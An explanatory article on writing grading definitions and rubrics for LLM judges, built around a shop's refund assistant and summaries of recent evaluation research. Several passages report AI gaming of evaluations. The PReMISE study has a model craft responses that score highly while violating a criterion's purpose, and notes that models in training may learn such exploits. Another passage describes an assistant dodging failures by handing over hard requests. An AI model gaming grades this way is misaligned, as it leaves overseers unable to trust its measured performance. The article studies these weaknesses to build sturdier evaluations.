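Unusual ranges can distort scores more. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen ranges, including 0.74 to 1.48, and converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. On the twelve ranges other than 0–5, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the same response's score on 0–5. Some of this is probably variation between runs, since the 0.74-to-1.48 range produced such differences on 28.8% of one benchmark's items in one part of the study and 13.8% in another. But results also differed between two ordinary ranges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average fell from 97.4 on the 0–5 scale to 93.3 on the 0–10 scale. If the shop changed its scale between March and June, it could mistake the effect of the new scale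 for a drop in quality.

More grades help most when the purpose is to rank outputs. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, had GPT-4o grade how relevant documents were to a search query, then sorted the documents by grade. Averaged over ten datasets, ranking quality (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.527 with two grades, which leave many documents tied, to 0.558 with three and 0.568 with five. It then levelled off, at 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. On one dataset, however, each increase in the number of grades made the ranking worse.

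### What an average can hide

Grades from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they have an order but no guaranteed equal distance between them. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as worth exactly as much as the step from 4 to 5. On the shop's scale, a 1 means a wrong refund decision. Suppose two versions of the assistant earn these grades on 100 messages:

| Grade | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
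| 5 | 20 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| **Mean** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

Version B gives 20 customers the wrong refund decision, and version A gives none. Their means are equal only because the scale treats the steps between grades as equal. If the shop valued grades 5, 4, 3 and 1 at 100, 95, 70 and 0, version A would average 91 and version B 77. With values of 100, 60, 50 and 0, version A would average 66 and version B 75. Both sets of values keep the grades in the same order, so the order alone isn't enough to determine which version is better.

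Rao and Callison-Burch's software has designers give each grade an explicit value, which at least makes the assumption visible. The shop can also report the number of replies at each grade beside the mean. If one version has at least as many replies as the other at or above every grade, its average is at least as high whatever values the shop picks, as long as higher grades get higher values.

### Naming the failure

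*AI Evals* recommends deriving named labels from real outputs. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 full records of user sessions and writes free-form notes on whatever went wrong. The team then groups similar notes into categories and counts them. They keep reading until new records stop revealing new kinds of failure, which usually takes at least 100 records. The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when an assistant says an order has shipped but has no way to look up the tracking link.

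The counts help a team decide what to fix first. The shop's candidate assistant failed on 28 messages. If 17 of the failed replies misstate the postage rule, one change to the assistant's instructions might fix most of the failures.

A reply can have several faults, so the rubric has to state whether graders should record all of them or only one. *AI Evals* suggests starting with the first failure in a session, because an early error often causes later ones. But if graders record only the first failure, the counts will understate faults that tend to come late.

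Each label also needs its own accuracy check. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of replies with 81% accuracy, but it found 70% of the replies that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. Checking every label properly takes a lot of expert work. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each kind of failure that an LLM judge has to detect, so probably only common or serious failures justify their own judge.

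### When the grader cannot tell

If the order record is missing, a grader can't check whether $64 is the right refund, and has to guess if the rubric allows only "pass" and "fail". *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which tested models on Polish appeal cases, used the label "undecidable" for allegations that couldn't be settled from the facts in the case description. An unfounded allegation leads to dismissal, while an undecidable one would normally lead to a request for more information.

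A middle grade is hard to interpret because it can mean either "partly right" or "not sure". *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of how well judges assess agents' use of tools, allowed grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, and GPT-5.4 gave 0.5 in 28.2% of its verdicts. The paper also tried reducing the three grades to two by counting every 0.5 as agreement with the reference. This raised GPT-5.4's score by 11.9 percentage points, and the new ranking of judges had almost no correlation with the old one. The paper concludes that the middle grade carries useful information about uncertainty, but the result is better evidence of how much a conversion rule can matter, since this one rewarded every judge that gave a 0.5.

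A "cannot assess" grade needs a scoring rule as well. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can leave the criterion out, give it zero, give it partial credit or count it as a failure. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 replies pass, 20 fail, and the grader can't assess 30. Leaving out the 30 gives a failure rate of 20/170, or 11.8%. Counting them as failures gives 25%, and if all 30 were good, the rate would be 10%. The shop should report the 30 separately, along with the range from 10% to 25%.

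LLM judges don't always use the option when they should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave judges 300 claims, each with evidence written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of them, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the reference labels (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), so measuring only accuracy would have counted them as successes. The shop could test its own judge by removing the refund policy from some prompts and counting how often it still gives a grade.

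The software around the judge can cause the opposite error. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that changed a verdict to "not enough information" when its rules couldn't trace the verdict to a passage. Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. The final results made the judges seem too cautious. The researchers saw the problem only when they recorded each verdict before and after the rules were applied.

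The rubric should also limit "cannot assess" to cases where information is missing. Otherwise graders can use it to avoid hard decisions, just as they use a middle grade.

### Counting several checks

Husain and Shankar suggest replacing a scale with several yes-or-no checks, such as whether an answer includes each of five expected facts. For the kettle, a good reply would tell the customer that they qualify for a refund, how much it is, that they have to return the kettle, when they will get the money, and who pays the postage. The assistant's reply gets four of the five right. The separate checks are more informative than a general score of 4 out of 5 because they show which fact was wrong. They also let a team follow gradual progress, which is one of the main reasons to use a scale.

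Specific checks can make judges agree much more. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) graded answers to unsolved biomedical questions, first with scores for broad qualities and then with a fixed list of five to eight checks per question. One check was whether an answer about Alzheimer's disease acknowledged that no therapy of the kind in question had entered a trial. With the checks, the rank correlation between LLM judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. However, a model wrote the lists, and judges who share a list will agree even if it omits something important. Jeong has not yet compared the grades with those of human experts.

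Using a plain count also means assuming equal steps again. The kettle reply's four correct facts don't make up for the fifth, which is wrong and would cost the customer money, so the shop may want to require replies to pass that check.

### Matching the format to the decision

Pass/fail is usually the best choice for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a version or send a reply, because the shop needs a boundary anyway and its graders should know where it is. When most outputs already pass and the shop wants to detect small improvements, a scale of about five grades, each with a description, is more efficient than pass/fail, as long as two graders' scores correlate well. A scale also suits ranking many outputs. Countable checks are better than a scale when the shop can list what a good reply has to contain.

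Named labels work well alongside pass/fail. A grader who fails a reply has usually found the fault already, so recording its name takes little extra time. A team can then use the pass rate to decide whether to release and the labels to plan fixes.

If the shop has to switch formats later, it should first grade one batch of replies with both the old format and the new one, to measure how much of any later change in grades comes from the switch.

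## Writing definitions that graders read the same way

Whichever set of grades the shop chooses, it has to define each grade in writing. Suppose the first draft is just "Pass if the reply is helpful." Two members of the support team grade the kettle reply, which promises the right refund but wrongly tells the customer to pay for postage. One passes it and the other fails it. Three faults in a definition can cause this disagreement, and each needs a different fix.

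### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

A definition is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. One grader may take "helpful" to mean polite and easy to follow, and the kettle reply is both. Another may take it to mean that the customer gets everything the policy promises, and this customer doesn't. These graders will disagree about every reply that is friendly but wrong, however carefully they read.

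A definition is vague if it has one meaning but no clear boundary. Suppose two graders agree that a helpful reply settles the refund request, and the assistant writes, "Your refund is on its way." One grader thinks this is enough, but the other thinks the customer also needs to know the amount and the date.

An omission is a case that the definition doesn't cover. For example, if the assistant hands the conversation to a human colleague, it hasn't settled the request, but it hasn't made a mistake either. Without a rule for handovers, each grader will make up their own.

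Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate ambiguity with "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and vagueness with "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Once a team decides that "harmful" means emotional harm, it still has to decide how much distress counts, so it makes sense to settle the meaning before the boundary.

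The shop can find out which fault caused a disagreement by asking each grader to explain the definition in their own words before they discuss the reply. If the explanations differ, the definition is ambiguous. If the explanations match but the verdicts on a close case differ, the definition is vague. If neither grader can point to a rule that applies, the definition has an omission.

An example resolves an ambiguity only if its label would differ between the competing readings. A polite, correct reply marked "pass" and a rude, wrong one marked "fail" fit both readings of "helpful". The kettle reply is a much better example because it passes under one reading and fails under the other.

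### Rewriting "the reply is helpful"

The shop first has to choose a meaning. It decides to check whether customers get correct information about their refunds, and it makes politeness a separate criterion. The definition is now "Pass if the reply gives correct refund information."

Graders also need to know which replies the definition applies to and what evidence to check them against. Anthropic's example of a grader for a refund agent has three conditions: the agent showed empathy, it explained the resolution clearly, and it based its response on the results of a policy lookup. Only the last condition specifies what evidence to check.

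"Correct" is still vague about missing facts, since a reply can be right in everything it states and leave out the postage. The shop therefore lists the facts that a reply has to contain. It then adds an example on each side of the boundary and a rule for missing documents:

| Part | Definition of "correct refund information" |
|---|---|
| Scope | Grade replies to customers who ask for a refund on an item that arrived damaged. Ignore tone and style. If the assistant hands the customer to a colleague, choose "handed over". |
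| Evidence | Use the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy in force on that day. Ignore what other shops do. |
| Pass | The reply gives the right decision. If a refund is due, it also makes clear the amount, that the customer has to return the item, when the money will arrive, and who pays the postage. All of this agrees with the evidence. |
| Fail | Any of these facts is wrong or missing, or the reply contradicts itself about one of them. |
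| Borderline pass | "We'll refund your $64 when the kettle reaches our warehouse. Please use the free return label." The reply doesn't mention postage, but the free label makes clear who pays. |
| Borderline fail | The same reply, with "We usually cover return costs" instead of the sentence about the label. The customer can't tell whether the shop will pay this time. |
| Missing information | If a document is missing, fail the reply if the remaining evidence already shows a mistake. Otherwise choose "cannot assess" and name the document. |

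Both graders should now fail the kettle reply, and "Your refund is on its way" fails too. The shop should report handovers separately, because an assistant could otherwise avoid failures by handing over every difficult request.

### Five definitions instead of two

The pass/fail definition has one boundary to explain, while a 1-to-5 scale has four. The shop already has anchors for 5, 3 and 1, so it needs to add 4 and 2:

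| Grade | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Correct, complete and clear |
| 4 | Right refund decision and no errors, but one fact missing |
| 3 | Right refund decision, with one error that would cost the customer money or time |
| 2 | Right refund decision, with two or more such errors |
| 1 | Wrong refund decision |

It is easy to find replies that get no grade, or a questionable one, under these definitions. A reply that leaves out two facts but contains no errors has no grade. A reply with the wrong warehouse address gets a 3, although the customer could lose both the kettle and the refund. A reply that grants a refund after the deadline gets a 1, although it costs the customer nothing.

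All these replies fail under pass/fail grading, but to use the scale, the shop has to rank missing facts, wrong facts and wrong decisions by severity. Many rubrics don't cover such trade-offs. The scale also needs eight examples to have one on each side of every boundary, while pass/fail needs only two.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested how both the detail of the instructions and the length of the scale affect LLM judges. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Choi and colleagues treated outputs like pupils and versions of the grading prompt like questions:

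P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the output, and b_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving grade k or higher. The parameter a measures how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of that point. Choi and colleagues made trivial changes to each prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They estimated a and b_k separately for each version but kept one θ for each output. They compared how wide a range of quality received the same grade under each version. If that width changes a lot between versions, the judge is sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter.

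Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded dialogue replies on five qualities such as naturalness and coherence. Across six of these judges, more detailed instructions reduced this sensitivity for 22 of the 30 judge-quality pairs and increased it for seven. GPT-4o's sensitivity on naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The detailed instructions hardly changed the reliability of the quality estimates, which is the share of their variation that doesn't come from estimation error.

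Scale length had more effect on reliability. On three of the qualities, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three grades and from 0.90 to 0.95 with five. Seven grades brought no consistent gain over five. Some of the improvement from three to five is automatic, because five grades carry more information. The results also measure only each judge's consistency with itself, so they don't show that five grades brought the judges closer to human opinion.

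### The two-expert test

Anthropic suggests that two experts in a task's subject should independently reach the same pass/fail verdict and be able to pass the task themselves. This test covers the instructions to the model as well as the rubric, because a model can't meet a requirement that appears only in the rubric.

Anthropic describes several cases in which a task's instructions didn't match its grading. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could fail because the tests required a script to be saved in a particular place that the instructions didn't specify. The evaluation organisation METR found tasks in which agents were instructed to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instruction, such as Claude, did worse than models that ignored it.

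The largest change came on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it did not match "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which it uses tools), the score rose to 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, it is unclear how many of the 53 points came from fixing the grading and tasks.

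In a product, a hidden requirement may still be a good reason to fail an output. If the assistant's instructions don't mention who pays for postage, the kettle reply still loses the customer money, even though failing it may seem unfair. The shop should keep the "fail" and correct the instructions. On a benchmark that compares models, it would be better to correct the task.

### The revision loop

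The two-expert test is easiest to run as a loop. Two graders label the same replies without talking to each other, find the clause behind each disagreement, amend it and label again. Suppose they start with 40 replies and disagree on seven:

| Disputed replies | Source of the disagreement | Fault | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three promise the money "soon" | "When the money will arrive" | Vagueness | Require a date, a number of days or an event, such as the item's arrival at the warehouse |
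| Two offer a replacement as well as a refund | No clause applies | Omission | Allow other offers if the refund information is correct |
| One is about an item that the customer ordered 33 days ago and received 28 days ago | The policy's 30-day limit | Ambiguity | Count from delivery |
| One contradicts itself in its last line | One grader missed the line | None | None |

The graders can't settle the 30-day question because the shop's policy is ambiguous, so whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide. The missed line is an ordinary slip and doesn't need a new clause. If the shop adds a sentence after every slip, the definition will become so long that graders start missing parts of it.

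Without the amendments, the clauses would have caused the same disagreements next week, even if a third person had settled all seven. The graders should now label all 40 replies again, because they may have agreed on labels that the amendments change. For example, both may have passed a reply that promised the money "soon". They also need to label a new batch, since better agreement on the old one may only mean that they remember the discussion. Some disagreements will remain however the clauses are worded, so the graders can stop revising when new batches produce no others.

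Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used a loop like this in *RIFT* to define common faults in rubrics. They divided 85 rubrics into four batches. Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of the first batch, GPT-5.2 proposed categories from them, and the experts corrected the proposals. In each later round, the experts labelled a new batch with the current definitions, noted anything the definitions didn't cover, and revised the definitions together. They stopped when no new faults appeared. In a final labelling round, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.64.

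Their definitions list cases that belong under a different label, and the shop's could do the same. For example, a rubric that requires a summary to be "clear and sufficiently detailed" without explaining those words has the fault of subjective language, while one that requires correct invoice totals without supplying them has the fault of missing grounding. Under the definition of "misaligned or rigid", annotators should use a "self-contradictory" label in some cases, but the list of labels doesn't include it. A team should reread the whole rubric after amending it to catch leftovers like this.

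### Why a first draft misses things

Graders' standards change as they read. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. In an example from *AI Evals*, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. The team may only realise how frustrating this is for customers after reading several conversations. Under a rubric written beforehand, every handover would probably have counted as correct.

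Starting with a detailed rubric can also make such problems harder to notice, because reviewers concentrate on its items and overlook what it leaves out. *AI Evals* therefore puts free-form notes on real outputs before the rubric as well. Once the shop has a rubric, it can still give graders a space to record any other problems they see.

Criteria drift also makes old grades out of date, so each grade should include the version number of its definition. As with a change of scale, the shop should regrade a sample of older replies before comparing grades from different months.

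An experiment with rubrics written by language models shows how much can depend on seeing outputs first. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B choose the better of two answers. The tests were JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and PPE, with about 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. In the rubric conditions, the judge checked each answer against every criterion separately, and the answer with the higher total won. The table shows the percentage of correct choices:

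| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined with the sample answers | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The best-known result, the fall from 55.6% to 42.9%, applies only to rubrics that the model wrote without seeing any answers. Because guessing would be right about half the time, ties may explain part of the fall to 42.9%. If both answers meet the same general criteria, their totals are equal and the judge can't pick a winner. Rubrics that the model wrote after seeing eight sample answers did far better, but they beat having no rubric in only one of the four tests.

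The refined rubrics did best in all four. The model split a criterion into narrower ones whenever more than two of the eight sample answers satisfied it. It also removed criteria that overlapped or that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The shop could likewise look for criteria that almost every reply satisfies, since these do little to separate good replies from bad ones.

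GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.1 showed a similar weakness in *RubricBench* (2026). It chose the better answer 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with one it had written, and 82.9% with one written by people. Evidently, it could apply a good rubric much better than it could write one. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues say this gap arises because models tend to write criteria about surface features, such as format and length, and miss unstated requirements, such as whether a plan is feasible.

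In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote better rubrics after seeing human-written ones for similar questions, though some of the criteria overlapped. Current models may have narrowed the gap, but it would still be sensible for the shop to have a model write the first draft and someone who knows the policy correct it against real replies.

### Eight common faults

The list that Qi and colleagues produced is useful for checking a draft. For the shop, the eight faults might look like this:

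| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "The reply is professional", with no explanation or examples |
| Non-atomic | A single point for a reply that is "correct, complete and polite" |
| Ungrounded | "The refund amount is correct", with no order record to check it against |
| Misaligned or rigid | "The reply contains the words 'return postage'" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion about who pays the postage |
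| Hackable | One point for every option the reply offers |
| Low signal | "The reply mentions the refund", which nearly every reply does |
| Redundant | Separate points for "clear" and "easy to understand" |

People and models tend to make different mistakes when they write rubrics. Among the rubrics that Qi and colleagues labelled, 87% of the model-written ones had subjective criteria, compared with 53% of the human-written ones. But 63% of the human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the model-written ones. Experts seem better at making a requirement specific, but they also turn their own habits into requirements.

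The number of faults in a rubric isn't a good measure of how well it works. Rubrics averaged 3.66 faults when judges disagreed with human preferences and 3.15 when they agreed, but the correlation was only 0.16. One missing criterion about postage could matter more to the shop than three redundant ones about clarity.

LLM judges can't reliably find these faults either. Dixit and Hosseini (*Are We Grading Properly?*, 2026) had five models look for them in 1,135 criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. One model labeled 1.6% of the rubrics hackable, and another labeled 41.9%. For each type of fault, the models' average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30. When the models checked whether answers met the criteria, their kappa was between 0.74 and 0.88, so graders can agree closely on whether an answer meets a criterion without agreeing on whether the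 criterion is good.

Dixit and Hosseini also measured how much one of the faults affects scores. Some criteria gave full credit for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split these criteria into separate items, divided the points equally, and graded the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 19. The ranking of six models stayed the same.

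The split versions aren't necessarily better. If a physician considers either of two treatments acceptable, an answer that recommends one of them deserves full credit. But the experiment does show that a rubric should state how to grade an output that meets only part of a criterion. Under the shop's definition, for example, a reply fails if any required fact is missing.

### Definitions that are easy to exploit

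Graders can agree on a definition that lets bad outputs through. In an example from *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a judge that looks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows only 30 days.

They measured this weakness in rubrics from several sources. For each criterion, one model wrote responses intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10. A third model, which didn't see the scores, judged whether each response violated the purpose. A response counted as a successful exploit if it scored at least 7 and the third model confirmed the violation.

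High agreement between judges doesn't make a rubric hard to exploit. Two of the sources had similar agreement, at 0.56 and 0.58 on a kappa-like coefficient, but exploits succeeded 52% of the time against one and 33% against the other. A third source had the lowest agreement, at 0.32, but exploits succeeded against it only 30% of the time.

Roy and colleagues then repaired the rubrics their method had produced. They had a model add clauses about what not to reward, set maximum scores for responses with certain faults, and replace abstract terms with things a judge could observe. Successful exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. When they allowed agreement to fall to 0.49, the exploit rate fell to 29.9%. They limited each revised criterion to 150 words and two clauses against exploitation, which stopped it from growing with every new exploit.

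These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the violations that the third model reported. The repairs barely changed the rubrics' accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers, at 64.9% compared with 65.0%. The repairs are probably most valuable when developers use grades as rewards in training, because a model in training may learn the same exploits by itself.

The shop can run a small version of this test by asking a model for replies that meet its definition but would annoy a customer. For example, a 900-word reply with the postage rule near the end would pass, because the definition tells graders to ignore style. The shop therefore also needs the separate criterion for clarity and tone.

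### When a precise definition measures the wrong thing

Making a definition more precise can make it worse. If the shop required the refund amount to appear in the first sentence, its graders would agree almost perfectly, but they would fail good replies that began with an apology. In an example Anthropic describes from τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

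Comparing grades with real outcomes can reveal this kind of problem. One study that Chen and colleagues summarise compared rubric scores with a business's conversion rates. Some qualities in the rubric correlated strongly with conversion rates, while others had almost no correlation. Including the unrelated qualities in the total score made it a worse predictor of conversion rates.

The shop can make a similar comparison. Suppose it grades 200 replies, and 160 pass. Within a week, 40 of those 160 customers (25%) write again about the same refund, as do 11 of the 40 customers whose replies failed (28%). Whether a reply passes seems to do little to predict whether it settles the matter. Someone should read the 40 conversations where a customer wrote again after a passing reply, because they may reveal a fact that the definition leaves out. Repeat messages are an imperfect measure too, since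 a customer who pays for postage by mistake may never complain.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object instead that some terms have several legitimate meanings, and that a precise definition hides the choice between them. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to identify library books that depicted "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show this. They also discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The judges' verdicts on what would benefit humanity differed in 85% of scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment proposed refining the principles until the verdicts agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people also disagree about such questions, and that agreement between the judges would only conceal this.

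Their objection is weak in the kettle example, because the shop has the authority to decide what its refund policy means. It is much stronger for a criterion such as "the answer is unbiased". One person may take this to mean treating every group identically, and another may take it to mean accounting for relevant differences between groups. A team can write a definition for each interpretation and report both pass rates to show readers how much the result depends on the choice.

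## One overall grade or many separate checks

The shop has a definition of correct refund information and also needs definitions for safety, clarity and tone. In a single call to the model, a judge could read all four definitions and return either one overall grade or four separate grades. Or the shop could make four calls, each with one definition, which is the default in Rao and Callison-Burch's software, Autorubric.

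### Reasons to split

An overall grade needs a definition that covers everything, including how a rude but correct reply compares with a polite but wrong one. A separate criterion only needs a line between passing and failing. *AI Evals* recommends one judge for each type of failure, and describes asking a judge to catch too many types as the most common mistake. A judge that only checks whether the assistant transferred a customer to a human when needed is easier to align with human labels than one that grades the whole conversation. It also needs less text, and irrelevant text can make a judge worse.

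Separate checks also show what went wrong. If the shop's overall pass rate falls from 90% to 84%, it knows only that something got worse. With separate checks, it might find that postage errors rose from 2% to 8% while everything else stayed the same. A judge can explain an overall grade in writing, but someone then has to read and sort the explanations.

Splitting the grade is also meant to prevent the halo effect, in which, for example, a pleasant tone raises the grade for accuracy. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this effect on practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which have five scores each. Good essays deserve high scores on several qualities, so Sunkavalli removed the variation that a statistical model attributed to essay quality and the judge's severity, then measured the correlation between what remained of the five scores. Across six inexpensive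 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call returned all five scores and 0.16 when each score had its own call. The correlation fell for five of the six judges.

People show the effect too. When models and trained raters scored the same traits on two sets of English essays, the models' median was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. In an earlier comparison, where the models and people graded different essays, the difference went the other way, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

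Less spill-over doesn't necessarily make the grades more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade nine datasets twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. In the 27 resulting comparisons of accuracy, the single call was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two. The difference was reliably within five points in 16, and the other seven were inconclusive.

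Both clear gains were on essays by language learners. Luna gained 5.9 points there overall, but its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Individual verdicts also changed more than the averages suggest. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of all items when the arrangement changed, compared with 13.8% of a sample when an identical whole-rubric request was repeated. A team that switches between arrangements should therefore regrade a batch, as it would after changing its scale.

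Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from the text the judges generated, and they have to reason about every criterion either way.

### RAND's test of five methods

A study from the research organisation RAND is much less favourable to splitting. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a model to predict experts' scores:

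| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One call with the experts' rubric and the output |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding a grader persona, decision rules and examples |
| List of items | A separate yes-or-no call for each required item, then a total |
| Criteria decomposition | A model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria |
| DSPy optimisation | Software searches for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic examples |

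They used four benchmarks that experts had graded. PERSUADE has school essays scored from 1 to 6, and HarmBench has responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 (refusal) to 3 (full compliance). BioTAQ has 48 answers about biology techniques, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6. The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. All five are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

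The error measure was normalised mean absolute error, where zero means the model's scores match the experts' exactly. It is the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, rescaled so that benchmarks with different scales can be compared.

In the best-known result for the single rubric, this error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than with baseline graders. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098, compared with 0.346 for Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading. On TwistDNA, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.129 for the small GPT-4.1 nano. The baseline graders also used the single-rubric prompt, so the comparison shows the benefit of a stronger model and does not measure whether one rubric is better than several checks.

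To answer that, we have to compare methods within the same model. Dev and colleagues tested criteria decomposition on two of the benchmarks:

| Model | Essays, single rubric | Essays, decomposed | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
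| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

Decomposition did worse in all ten cases, although GPT-4.1's difference on the essays is negligible.

The weights are one likely cause. An algorithm chose them to minimise error on synthetic examples, which GPT-4.1 had written and o4-mini had checked. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted these examples too closely to work well on real ones.

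The much larger losses on HarmBench may have another cause. Its rubric consists mostly of conditions that can each rule out a response. A response doesn't count if it is harmless, if it is harmful but unrelated to the request, or if it contains no code when code was requested. A weighted total of nine subcriteria can give such a response partial credit when it should get zero.

The list of items had mixed results. On BioTAQ, where the experts had also graded item by item, it lowered the error for the three smaller models (from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku) but slightly raised it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. That test had only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. On TwistDNA, the list raised the error for all five models.

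The study also included a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with non-experts. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, it was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, but this difference was not statistically significant. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 with a person and $0.19 with GPT-4.1.

### Predicting a score and finding a fault

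RAND's results are compatible with the advice to build one judge per failure type, because the two concern different tasks. On PERSUADE, an expert gives each essay a single grade, and a model does well if its grade is close to the expert's. The expert's grade already reflects how much they think grammar matters relative to argument. A model that scores the parts separately has to match that view when it weights them, so it could score every part correctly and still get the total wrong.

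A shop that wants to find postage errors needs a judge that flags replies with the error and no others, not one that predicts a total score. It can test the judge against human labels for that error. RAND's error measure covers only final scores, so it can't show whether separate judges are good at detecting individual faults.

Splitting a grade into separate checks can still reduce accuracy when quality depends on the whole output. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared breaking an answer into small claims with applying one rubric to the whole answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the whole-answer rubric was more accurate for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points. On QAMPARI, where questions have many correct answers, it led by 1.75 to 7 points. On a third dataset, splitting was at least as accurate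 for every judge.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar finding in their survey. They say this happens because checking small pieces makes it harder to notice what is missing. The reply "We'll refund your $64" contains one claim, which is correct, so a judge that checks only the claims in the reply would pass it. The shop avoids this by splitting the rubric instead of the reply, with one check for each fact the customer needs.

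The rule for combining the grades can also lower agreement with human graders. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that separate criteria don't consistently bring judges closer to human graders. One rule it tested ranks one output above another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion. A single disagreement about a minor criterion can then change the result. On one task, GPT-4o's rank agreement with people was 0.167 with separate criteria and this rule, compared with 0.536 with one holistic prompt.

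### Weighted sums, pass-all and gates

Suppose the shop gives its four checks weights of 0.4 for refund facts, 0.3 for safety, 0.2 for clarity and 0.1 for tone. A check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Three rules give very different results for the same grades:

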